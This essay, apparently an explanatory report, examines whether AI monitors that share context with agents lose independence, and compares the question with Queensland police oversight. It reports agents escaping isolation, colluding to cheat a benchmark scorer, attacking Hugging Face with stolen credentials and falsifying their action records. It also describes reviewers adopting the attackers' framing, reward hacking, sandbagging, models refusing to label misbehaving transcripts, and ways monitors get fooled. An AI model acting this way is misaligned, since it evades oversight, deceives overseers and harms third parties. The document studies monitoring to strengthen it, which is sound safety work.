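# Do AI monitors lose independence when they share context with the agents they watch?

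## Monitors that share context with the agents they watch, and what independence means

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act as well as write. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts, observes what happened, and repeats. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect each other's actions or knowledge, whether through messages or only a shared folder.

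Agents act faster than people can read. Reid and colleagues describe how human reviewers under this load start to over-trust what they see and come to answer repeated approval requests by reflex. Developers therefore hand part of the checking to other AI systems. A monitor, or oversight agent, is an AI system that checks another agent's actions and can flag, block or report them. It makes a false approval when it passes something it should have flagged, and a false alarm when it flags something acceptable.

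A language model's answer depends on its context, meaning all the text available to it when it answers. A monitor's context may contain only a list of the agents' actions, or it may also include the whole conversation in which they planned those actions, with their reasons and excuses. A monitor that has the conversation knows more, but it has also read the agents' side at length. Can it still judge independently, and if not always, when does it lose that independence? People who oversee police forces, banks and company accounts faced a version of this question long before language models existed.

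### In-band and out-of-band monitors

An in-band monitor works inside the same conversation, message channel or workspace as the agents it checks. An out-of-band monitor works apart from them and sees only records selected for it, such as a list of commands or the final code.

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026; first posted September 2025 and since revised) describes an in-band design for a shared conversational space, a channel that agents from different vendors all read and write. A Sentinel Agent watches the messages there and raises alerts, and a separate Coordinator Agent decides how to respond, up to cutting off the offending agent. The Sentinel can run beside a single agent and intercept its messages, act as a gate through which all traffic must pass, or listen to everything without delaying it. Gosmar and Dahl built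 the listening version and tried it on a small travel-booking system, where it posts its alerts in the shared channel for every participant to see.

The stated reason for letting the Sentinel hear everything is that some threats, such as collusion and coordinated manipulation, exist only at the level of the system. Each agent sees only its own part of the conversation, so none of them can detect these threats, but a Sentinel that sees the whole conversation might.

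*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point more precisely. Suppose an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to other agents, splits a harmful job into requests and sends each to a different sub-agent. The harm is visible in the sub-agents' combined transcripts (the records of their messages and actions) but not in any single one. A monitor that reads each transcript separately can therefore miss it, just as a monitor that reads a conversation one message at a time can miss harm spread across messages. The natural place to watch is the orchestrator's transcript, which contains every request. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, likewise treats collusion as a risk in populations of agents and cautions that oversight designed for single agents may not scale to them.

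This is a good argument for giving a monitor a wide view, but a weaker one for having it take part in the conversation, since someone could combine the transcripts afterwards and pass them to a monitor that never took part. In practice, though, the two designs differ by degree, because the combined transcripts include the agents' arguments, and an out-of-band monitor with a wide enough view ends up reading much of what an in-band one reads.

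Gosmar and Dahl's Sentinel tests do not settle whether the wide view helps. Using a small model, Gemma 4 12B, the Sentinel caught 419 of 500 attacks (83.8%) and raised false alarms on 57 of 500 harmless messages (11.4%). That seems respectable for a model running on a laptop. But the 1,000 messages came from 946 conversations, so the Sentinel almost never had earlier messages that could inform or mislead it. Gosmar and Dahl also did not test collusion.

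Gosmar and Dahl describe the listening Sentinel as an independent observer, and it is independent in the engineering sense, as a separate component that can change without the agents changing. For oversight, a monitor is independent to the extent that its verdict depends on the evidence and the rule, and not on the agent's framing, arguments or relationship with the monitor. A separate program can fail that standard. A Sentinel built on a language model reads every message, and Gosmar and Dahl point out that a single erroneous or hostile message can influence the reasoning of every agent that reads it.

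### Co-optation, and four routes to it

The sociologist Philip Selznick established the term *co-optation* in the study of organisations with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He used it to mean absorbing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability. The book is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in a poor region of the American South. The agency needed local allies, so it deliberately brought established farming interests into its policy-making. It kept its political support, but those interests shifted its farm and land policies in their favour.

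*Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) traces a line of research on how interest groups struggle for power within organisations back to this book. O'Toole and Meier (2004), in *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, tested the idea on five years of performance data from 500 organisations. They found that individual partners in a public body's network can bias what it does in favour of its better-off clients, but they acknowledged that such networks can also bring it great benefits.

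Co-optation has a looser meaning when applied to monitors. It is the process by which an overseer comes to adopt the aims or outlook of those it oversees, and nobody has to plan it. An agent may explain itself at length only because its training rewarded explanations, and the monitor's standards may still slip. The best-known human parallel is regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it regulates instead of the public. "Aims" and "outlook" here describe patterns in what a model does and imply nothing about feelings. Reid and colleagues attach the same caveat to "planning" and "colluding".

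There are at least four ways this could happen to an AI monitor.

One is persuasion, in which the monitor accepts the agent's reasons for an action, such as that a deletion was necessary or that a rule was never meant for cases like this. Language models may be easy to persuade. Reid and colleagues describe a conformity bias, in which models trained to be agreeable with a user defer to an apparent consensus instead of checking for themselves. They cite Zhu and colleagues, who found a strong relationship between an agent's confidence in its initial answer and its later conformity.

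The way a conversation describes an action can bias a monitor even if nobody argues that the action is acceptable. For example, if the conversation calls an action "clearing out test files", the monitor might check whether clearing out test files is allowed without checking that they were test files.

A monitor may also share goals or loyalties with the agents it watches. A designer may give it the team's objective as well as its oversight duty, so that every flag it raises delays its own task. Or the monitor may start to favour one side because of the material it reads, as happened when AI agents analysing the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took the attackers' side.

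Finally, a monitor may lose independence through familiarity or shared authorship. After fifty uneventful turns of cooperation, it may treat the next turn as routine. It may also be more lenient toward work that it wrote, or that its context presents as its own.

Real transcripts mix these routes. "We agreed yesterday that this was fine" is an argument, a framing and an appeal to a relationship in one line. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Removing the agents' explanations from what the monitor reads blocks persuasion but leaves a shared goal unchanged. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents who vote on an answer give their first response before they see anyone else's. That should help against persuasion and conformity, but not much against a task description that misled everyone from the start.

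### A test for lost independence

A tester can easily run the same language model monitor with and without a piece of context, which is impossible with a bank examiner who has had months of friendly contact with a bank. The tester first shows the monitor an action and everything that bears on whether it broke the rule (the command, its output, and the rule itself) and records the verdict. The tester then gives a fresh copy of the monitor the same material plus one addition and records the verdict again. Depending on which route is being tested, the addition might be the agent's argument, a flattering description of the action, the team's goal, or a long stretch of earlier conversation. The tester repeats this over a large mix of actions already known to be bad or fine, and compares false approvals and false alarms with and without the addition.

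A model's answers can vary from run to run, so each condition needs repeating. The variation may be small, though. When Gosmar and Dahl ran Gemma 4 twice at the setting that minimises randomness, it gave identical verdicts on all 1,000 messages.

The tester needs both error rates to interpret the result. If the addition raises false approvals and lowers false alarms, the monitor has become more lenient. If both rise, it has become worse at telling good from bad. If both fall, the addition probably contained real information, which means the tester did not hold the evidence fixed.

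It is hard to tell from the catch rate alone whether a monitor is lenient or bad at telling attacks from harmless actions. The second model in the Sentinel tests, Qwen3 8B, caught 43% of the attacks and looked like a far worse judge than Gemma 4, but much of the gap came from how it scaled its risk scores. When Gosmar and Dahl used half of the data to choose a lower threshold for it, its catch rate on the other half rose from 40% to 69%, while false alarms rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. A monitor that a long conversation has made lenient has lost independence even if it still ranks actions correctly, but in that case a lower threshold might fix most of the problem.

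A monitor that changes its verdict because of new evidence has not lost its independence. Suppose a monitor flags an agent for deleting a database. The agent says the owner ordered the deletion in a ticket, and the monitor opens the ticket and finds the order. The monitor should then withdraw the flag. Under the definition, an independent monitor's verdicts follow the evidence, so a monitor that never changed its verdict would also lack independence.

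The harder case is an agent that only says the owner approved. That statement is evidence only to the extent that agents acting properly are more likely to make it than agents acting improperly. If both are equally likely to make it, it should not affect the monitor's verdict. A tester can create this condition by attaching the same uncheckable arguments equally often to good and bad actions. Any effect the arguments have on the verdicts is then undue influence. This standard may be too strict for some purposes. In ordinary use, honest agents may well give better explanations than dishonest ones, and a monitor that gave explanations some weight would then be right more often than not but still fail the test.

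In a shared workspace, an agent's claim can also come to look like a fact. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, looked for the list, found nothing, and created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, even though humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. An in-band monitor with access to that folder would have seen the file too, so a tester who wants to hold evidence fixed has to know where each piece of it came from.

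### What a shared mistake costs

A second check is worth having because it may catch what the first one missed. Let the first check miss a bad action with probability p, and the second with probability q. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss with probability pq. In general the probability that both miss is

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

where r is the correlation between the misses. The formula is just the definition of correlation rearranged. Score each check 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The chance of a joint miss is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages, pq, plus their covariance. And the covariance is r times the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)).

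Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad actions, and r is the correlation between their misses. At r = 0, both checks miss 1% of bad actions. At r = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, and the second check misses 55% of the bad actions that the first missed, instead of 10%. Each check's own miss rate is still 10%, so testing them separately would not reveal the correlation.

The agent itself can be the first check, since a well-trained agent should decline to do most bad things. The monitor is there for when it doesn't. If a misleading document convinces the agent that a bad action is fine, and the monitor reads the same document, the monitor is most likely to fail when it is needed.

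Shared training is another source of correlation, besides shared context. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. (This figure differs from r, which concerns how often they are wrong together.) Using models from different companies should reduce the correlation that comes from shared training, but it may do little about the correlation that comes from reading the same text. The AI Village agents came from several companies, and the phantom list still spread among them.

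Some actions are also harder than others for any check to catch. The Sentinel results include an example. Gosmar and Dahl combined Gemma 4 with a few simple rules that search messages for suspicious phrases. The rules alone missed 370 of the 500 attacks. Gemma 4 missed 81, and the rules missed all of those too, so adding them caught no more attacks and produced 27 extra false alarms. Yet r is only about 0.26, the highest value possible with miss rates that far apart, so a second check can be worthless even when the correlation is modest.

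### When the better-informed monitor does worse

An invented example, with every number made up, shows how the extra information trades off against the bias. Agents take 50 bad actions. An out-of-band monitor, which sees only the actions, catches 35 of them. An in-band monitor, which also reads the conversation, would catch 42 if the agents stayed silent about what they were doing and 25 if they argued their case every time. If a share s of the bad actions comes with an argument, the in-band monitor catches

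42(1 − s) + 25s = 42 − 17s

on average. This equals 35 when s is 7/17, or about 41%. With arguments attached to a fifth of the bad actions, the in-band monitor is ahead, with 38.6 catches to 35. At three fifths it is behind, with 31.8.

The 7 is the monitor's gain in catches from seeing the conversation, and the 17 is its loss when an agent argues. If a remedy raised its catches on argued actions from 25 to 30, the break-even point would move to 7/12, about 58%. If the remedy raised them to 35, the in-band monitor would never be the worse choice on this measure.

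The value of s depends on the agent, though. An agent that is trying to get something past the monitor will argue every time if arguing works, which raises s to 1 and lowers the number of catches to 25. An agent that is merely mistaken argues as often as it usually does, which is a lot if it tends to justify each step.

The example also leaves out false alarms, which could change the ranking. A check that never reads the conversation cannot be manipulated by its content, but it may also be unable to recognise innocent behaviour. One component of the Sentinel looks only at the timing, repetition and length of messages. On a separate set of longer conversations, Gosmar and Dahl found that it flagged 40 of 50 hostile conversations and 25 of 50 harmless ones, including every conversation in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question.

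Running both monitors and acting when either raises a flag helps less the more their misses are correlated. On argued actions, the invented out-of-band monitor misses 30% and the other misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 15% of the 50 bad actions, or between seven and eight, compared with 15 actions for the out-of-band monitor alone. At r = 0.5, both miss about 13, so the second monitor catches only about two more bad actions and adds its own false alarms.

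## AI reviewers of the 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, which they used to look for a general method of cheating the benchmark's scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. About 95% of the agents involved ran on HPIM, an unreleased OpenAI research model, and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

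This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), and a copy of the message board with over 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading.

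The AI reviewers, which often managed sub-agents, looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the three investigators to inspect. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to spot-check it, but transcript passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and the reviewers' write-ups often failed to highlight the most important findings. In practice, the investigators had to defer substantially to the AI reviewers.

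The reviewers were out-of-band monitors. They started more than two weeks after the attack, had taken no part in it and had no stake in the attacking agents' goal, and the agents could not talk to them. But the reviewers read what the agents had written to themselves and to one another. The case therefore shows what can happen when a monitor is separate from the agents but still reads the agents' own full account of events.

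### One malicious act and two lenient reviews

According to Wijk and colleagues, the Sol reviewers often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The researchers worried that the reviewers' summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deceptions, and exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Leniency alone would explain the charity but not the exaggeration. A reviewer that retells events from the agents' point of view would produce both, because the agents' reasoning is full of excitement about their project.

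In an example the investigators give in a footnote, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocuous description that did not match the change. The Sol reviewer that wrote up the episode did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive, which made its account substantially misleading. When the investigators had another Sol reviewer look at the same behaviour, it replied that the original write-up may have overstated the concern. It argued that the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board, and that for all the agent knew, it might have had the repository owner's approval too.

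Approval from fellow attackers has no bearing on whether the agent was allowed into someone else's repository, but the reviewer, like the attackers themselves, treated the attackers' board as able to authorise actions. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compared this argument to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job. The reviewer also suggested that the repository's owner might have given permission. Real permission would change the verdict, but an agent that had it would hardly need stolen credentials or a false description.

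The follow-up review should have corrected the original one, but it went further in the wrong direction. The same model produced both reviews of the episode, and the second reviewer evidently had access to the earlier account, since it commented on it. A second opinion produced under those conditions is worth little, whether or not it agrees with the first.

The investigators say "often" but give no count. Their finding is a judgement by three experienced researchers who read a great deal of Sol's output, backed by one example that they describe in detail.

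### Why the reviewers may have been lenient

The investigators did not report testing Sol with and without the attackers' reasoning and messages, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

Sol may simply have been unreliable, since it also made mistakes that had nothing to do with sympathy. One reviewer overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators used Sol to search for transcripts in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, it found 96 but missed several others, including one from the agent that founded the message board. Wijk and colleagues attribute this mainly to the complexity of the material. But carelessness should produce accounts that are too harsh about as often as accounts that are too kind, and the pattern they describe is one of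 excessive kindness.

The length of the transcripts does not explain that pattern well either. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on synthetically extended transcripts of a simulated bank-transfer task. Past 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. This failure favors malicious runs by comparison, but its main symptom is too much suspicion, whereas the Hugging Face reviewers showed too little.

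Prompting probably accounts for some of the leniency. The investigators got somewhat better results after adjusting their prompts, and they think different prompts could partly mitigate many of the problems. One of the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI was what the agents' reasoning was and how it evolved. A model asked why an agent did something will tend to give the agent's reasons, and those can easily become excuses if nobody also asks whether the act was permitted. But the investigators also believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, which would mean that the prompts were at most half of the problem.

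GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been lenient because it was reviewing transcripts from itself and a related model. If so, it should have judged them more leniently than a model from another company would have, but the investigators reported no comparison with an unrelated reviewing model, so this remains untested. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest batch, 122 came from Sol and 1,074 from HPIM. Outsiders cannot tell how closely the two models are related, because OpenAI redacted some of the context on how it trained and used HPIM.

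Some evidence from elsewhere counts against a simple version of the kinship explanation. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of runs in which agents, including GPT-5.4, cheated on programming and system-administration tasks, and had GPT-5.4 score the runs for suspicion. GPT-5.4 was slightly better at telling cheating from honest work when the agent was GPT-5.4 than when it was Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5.4 may just have cheated more blatantly, and a suspicion score leaves less room for sympathy than a narrative does. Experiments on AI agents that judge their peers address the question more directly.

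A reviewer based on the same model as the agents, or a similar one, might also understand their messages more easily than an unrelated reviewer would. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents on the message board often seemed to understand messages that contained too little context for an outsider, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models.

Finally, Sol may have deceived the investigators on purpose. They saw no specific case of it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed one. Copies of Sol had cooperated in the attack while recognising that it was unwanted, and reading about collusion might make a model more inclined to collude. The footnoted example weighs slightly against deliberate deception, because the follow-up reviewer stated its reasons openly, and a model trying to protect the attackers would have done better not to mention the board's approval.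 But the original reviewer's fault was an omission, which would look the same whether or not it was deliberate.

The evidence best fits a model that adopted the framing of whatever it read, encouraged by prompts that asked it to explain the agents' behaviour. Kinship with the agents may have added to this, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Whether the investigators had a choice

Albergotti treated the investigation as a real-world test of whether people can use AI to keep other AI in check, and concluded that the approach fell short. Greenblatt himself half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation".

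A more specific objection is that GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed an attack in which copies of it took part. If such models ever really colluded, a review by the same model would produce a reassuring report when people most needed an accurate one. Wijk and colleagues concede much of this, saying that their method was not robust to deception by the reviewers.

They defend their use of AI by saying that a similar investigation without it would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Albergotti estimates that the transcripts are as long as roughly 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, three people reading full-time would need about thirteen years to finish them, and they would still have the message board to read.

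That justifies using AI, but not relying on one model. Having another company's model review even fifty transcripts would have given some idea of how much of the charitable interpretation was specific to Sol. This might have been hard to arrange. Sol's own cybersecurity filters interfered until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) also reports that two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label transcripts of misbehaving agents.

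### The investigators' own ties to OpenAI

The human investigators acknowledge that they were not fully independent of OpenAI either. They took no payment, but they accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, could redact any non-public information, and limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in their private report to the company. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

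In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues add that they were conscious that a report that made OpenAI regret its openness might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators in after the next serious incident. They write that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims. This is a mild form of co-optation, because the relationship with OpenAI influenced the verdict, or at least its wording. Readers cannot tell how much, since they have no version written without that concern for comparison.

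The investigators also got most of their evidence through this relationship, so a more hostile team might have written a blunter report with much less evidence behind it. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a far more complete set. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered their questions in some depth.

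And the humans could disclose the pressure they were under. Sol's summaries came with no such warning.

### How well monitors do on labelled transcripts

Nobody can calculate an error rate for Sol's review because nobody knows the right answer for most of the 1,300 transcripts. METR (2025) had built a dataset that makes such measurements possible, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with behaviour worth labelling. The main categories are reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms.

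METR searched its existing records and found 103 runs with unprompted reward hacking, but no severe sandbagging. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways. The model kept mentioning these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit out the references, changing phrases like "I'm supposed to sabotage" to "I want to sabotage". Each monitor then read a transcript in chunks and scored it from 0 to 10. At a threshold that produced false alarms on 5% of the harmless runs, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

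Those figures are good, and they come from monitors that read the full transcripts, including the reasoning where it was available. METR also tried telling monitors that were looking for sandbagging which model had produced a transcript, but this made no difference. However, a monitor could identify a related model in other ways, and similar writing styles might matter more than a name.

The misses included some obvious cases. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program instead tampered with the clock used to score it. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as monitor, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and said that the agent had made valid improvements without interfering with any timers. METR treats this as a failure to notice the tampering. So a false approval that reads like a defence of the agent can result from a missed detection rather than bias toward the agent.

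In October 2026 Hall and Thompson reran the tests with newer monitors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% rate of false alarms, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. After a year of rapid progress in AI, monitors had become better at detecting reward hacking, but their detection of sandbagging had barely changed. METR had earlier suggested a possible reason, which is that an agent imitating a weaker model may leave nothing suspicious in any single transcript for even a better monitor to find.

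When misbehaviour is rare, most of the flags from a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate are wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts are bad and the monitor catches 87% of those. It correctly flags 87 transcripts and wrongly flags 495, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. If one transcript in a thousand is bad, it catches about nine and still raises about 500 false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that using current models to catch nearly every instance of a behaviour is not feasible, but that the models are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. They leave open whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

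The two tasks were different, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the Hugging Face review. The MALT monitors answered a narrow question with a number. The investigators already knew that the Hugging Face agents had misbehaved, and they needed a fair description of what the agents did and why, which leaves much more room for framing. A model could well flag a transcript as cheating and still write a charitable account of it.

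The transcripts also differed from those in MALT, where a sandbagging agent's reasoning often amounts to a confession, partly because of METR's edits. METR also warns that the prompted examples are often obvious. The Hugging Face agents wrote many incriminating things, but they also wrote justifications, and hundreds of other agents agreed with them.

### What a monitor gains from an agent's reasoning

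An agent's reasoning can expose its misconduct or excuse it, so researchers have to measure how much that reasoning helps a monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured this with a wide set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one kind of test, the agent gets a coding task it cannot complete honestly. If its code passes the checks, it must have cheated, and the researchers can see whether the monitor noticed. In another, they add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the agent's answer.

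The researchers scored each monitor by multiplying its catch rate by the share of innocent cases it correctly passed, so random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final answers did moderately well. Those that saw only its reasoning did significantly better, and those that saw everything generally did best. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also asked the agent follow-up questions and showed the monitor the agent's reasoning about them, which substantially improved the results in many of the tests. This improvement is a reason to allow some contact between monitor and agent, at least while agents reason candidly.

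Access to the agent's reasoning helped the monitors less when the misbehaviour took no thought. In tests where an agent's tools failed and it claimed to have finished the job anyway, some of the lies were not evident in its reasoning. All the monitors were OpenAI models, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that shared habits of expression may have inflated the scores for OpenAI agents.

Bercovich and colleagues measured how much detection suffers without the agent's reasoning. They prepared three versions of each of their 3,632 cheating runs: the original, one in which they rewrote the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of cheating but kept the technical actions, and one in which they removed all the agent's commentary. GPT-5.4 scored these runs and 2,352 honest runs for suspicion. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 82% of the original runs, 62% of the rewritten ones and 44% of those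 without commentary.

The drop from 82% to 44% may overstate the effect. The honest runs have the same average score in all three comparisons, which suggests that they kept their commentary throughout. If so, the 44% figure comes from comparing cheating runs without commentary to honest runs with it, and a monitor that never saw any commentary might do better or worse. The loss is also smaller on a broader measure, the probability that a random cheating run scores higher than a random honest one, which fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

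In MALT, METR found that hiding agents' reasoning from monitors meaningfully hurt the detection of sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, perhaps because cheating usually shows up in the code itself. METR had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning, so the evidence on reward hacking is weak.

The Hugging Face transcripts give another reason to read agents' reasoning. In about 7% of them, agents that wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers made small falsifications in the record of their actions. These agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, and some explicitly discussed plans to falsify the record there. A reviewer that saw only the recorded actions would have avoided exposure to the agents' excuses but missed the reasoning, which the agents had left alone.

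None of these experiments had agents argue their case to the monitor. The rewritten runs in *Terminal Wrench* come closest, but they only removed admissions from the agent's reasoning and did not add a defence. A monitor still did better with that reasoning than with none. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports that more context can hurt because an agent's reasoning can mislead the judge.

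Guan and colleagues saw something similar outside their experiments. In a small number of cases during OpenAI's own training runs, text in an agent's final response fooled their monitors. The agent seemed to have aimed that text at the reward model, the system that grades answers in training. The researchers suggest combining monitors that see different parts of the record. This would help to the extent that those monitors miss different things, which the researchers leave for future work to test.

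## Queensland's police watchdog and research on police integrity

The Australian state of Queensland created a police watchdog that relied on police officers to do most of its investigating. In 1987, after journalists repeatedly exposed corruption, the state government appointed the lawyer Tony Fitzgerald to lead a public inquiry. His 1989 report found pervasive corruption in the police and attributed it partly to the way the force handled complaints against its own officers. Fitzgerald called its Internal Investigations Section a "friendly, sympathetic, protective and inept overseer". The state also had a Police Complaints Tribunal, but it could only make recommendations to a minister, and acting on them almost always meant sending the case back to the police.

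Fitzgerald recommended a permanent independent body, and the state created the Criminal Justice Commission in 1989. It could hold public hearings, use covert methods and compel people to give evidence, even against themselves. Under Fitzgerald's plan, the Commission would investigate official misconduct itself, and independent tribunals would impose penalties up to dismissal.

### How the Commission came to depend on the police

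The plan began to fail almost at once, according to *Review of the Crime and Corruption Commission's activities*, a submission to the state parliament by the criminologists Prenzler and Ransley (2025). In 1990–91 the Commission received 1,918 complaints, about three-quarters of them concerning police, and had roughly 13 investigators on duty, or nearly 150 complaints per investigator. The original law required the Commission to investigate "all" complaints of misconduct. Parliament deleted that word in 1992, and after that the Commission could refer complaints back to the organisation they concerned.

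By 1994 the Commission was referring 64% of public complaints to the police for investigation. It investigated 18% itself and 7% jointly with the police. But most of its investigators were police officers on secondment, who worked at the Commission while remaining employees of the force. If seconded officers handled nearly all of that 18%, police were involved in investigating almost nine in ten complaints.

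The Commission knew this was risky. In 1996 it said that the police service had not yet shown it could investigate its own members effectively and impartially. Fitzgerald had expected some secondments alongside specialist civilian staff, but Prenzler and Ransley describe a body that depended almost entirely on police investigators, with limited supervision by lawyers.

Mark Le Grand, who ran the Commission's Official Misconduct Division throughout the 1990s, described more safeguards to the Commission of Inquiry relating to the Crime and Corruption Commission (2022), which Fitzgerald led with the retired judge Alan Wilson. Le Grand said that the Commission he had worked for recruited permanent civilian investigators, whose only loyalty was to it, and spread them across its teams. Lawyers led those teams and regularly reviewed the investigations. The two accounts differ mainly over how much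 this supervision achieved, which can't be determined from the Commission's structure alone.

### Prenzler's test of capture

Much earlier, Tim Prenzler had asked in *Civilian oversight of police* (2000) whether the police had captured the Commission. He was applying the theory of regulatory capture, which is usually about industries and the agencies that regulate them. He reviewed reports on significant issues involving the Commission and the police to see how firmly the Commission had enforced the rules and directed the force.

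Prenzler found cases of zealous enforcement, which a fully captured watchdog would be unlikely to pursue, but the Commission's general approach was weak. He also identified three features that exposed it to capture: it relied on seconded police investigators, ran joint operations with the police against organised crime, and helped the police manage themselves. The last two gave the Commission reasons to want good relations with the force even when no seconded officer was involved in a case.

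Prenzler concluded that the available evidence did not confirm direct capture. His strongest evidence of harm came from audits of investigations, which indicated that police involvement in investigations and discipline contributed to many complaints ending without any action against an officer.

Complaints can fail at several points, though, and not all of these failures reflect on the watchdog's judgement. A seconded investigator may go easy on a colleague, which would be a failure of independence inside the Commission. But the police may also ignore a finding the Commission has made against an officer, as often happened. The Commission's 1997 review of police reform reported that the police service had rejected many of the matters the Commission referred for discipline, or reduced them to reprimands and counselling. The misconduct tribunals, which should have prevented this, went largely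 unused because of delays and frequent dismissals.

Prenzler offered three other explanations for the weak oversight, which could also have worked in combination. The Commission may have had a policy of appeasement, avoiding confrontation with the police. It may have had an overly legalistic culture, in which lawyers focused on criminal prosecutions even though disciplinary cases needed less proof. Or its quality control may have been inadequate, so poor investigations went unnoticed.

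An early scandal gives some support to the legalistic explanation. Between 1990 and 1992 the Commission investigated politicians' travel expenses and found that 54 members of parliament had made 225 journeys that their duties could not justify, including family holidays and trips to concerts. The public prosecutor advised that the evidence for prosecution was limited. Nobody was charged, and no names were published. The outcome was just as mild although the Commission did not rely on politicians to carry out its investigations. However, politicians controlled its budget and powers, so it also had reasons to be careful with them.

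Investigators substantiated about 14% of the complaints they looked into before the Fitzgerald Inquiry, and an average of 27% in the four years after the new system was in place. The increase suggests real improvement rather than capture, but the rate depends on which complaints get a full investigation. The Commission had also introduced an informal process for resolving complaints. If this process handled the weaker ones, the rate among the rest would have risen even if investigators were no tougher.

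Prenzler recommended separating the police and the regulator more clearly, regularly assessing the quality of the regulator's work, and ending its role in facilitating police management. Quality assessment would help whichever explanation was right, but separation would do little about a legalistic culture or a shortage of staff.

Queensland moved in the opposite direction with a 2001 law that made it a general principle that public bodies should deal with misconduct by their own staff. The watchdog changed its name twice and is now the Crime and Corruption Commission. In 2023–24 it assessed 5,139 complaints from across the public sector and completed 46 investigations, equal to 0.9% of the number of complaints.

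### How researchers measure police integrity

Complaint figures are ambiguous because nobody knows how many complaints are true. A rise may mean officers are behaving worse, or people have begun to trust the complaints system. Complaints about Queensland police rose after the Fitzgerald reforms, but complaints alleging serious assault and fabricated evidence fell.

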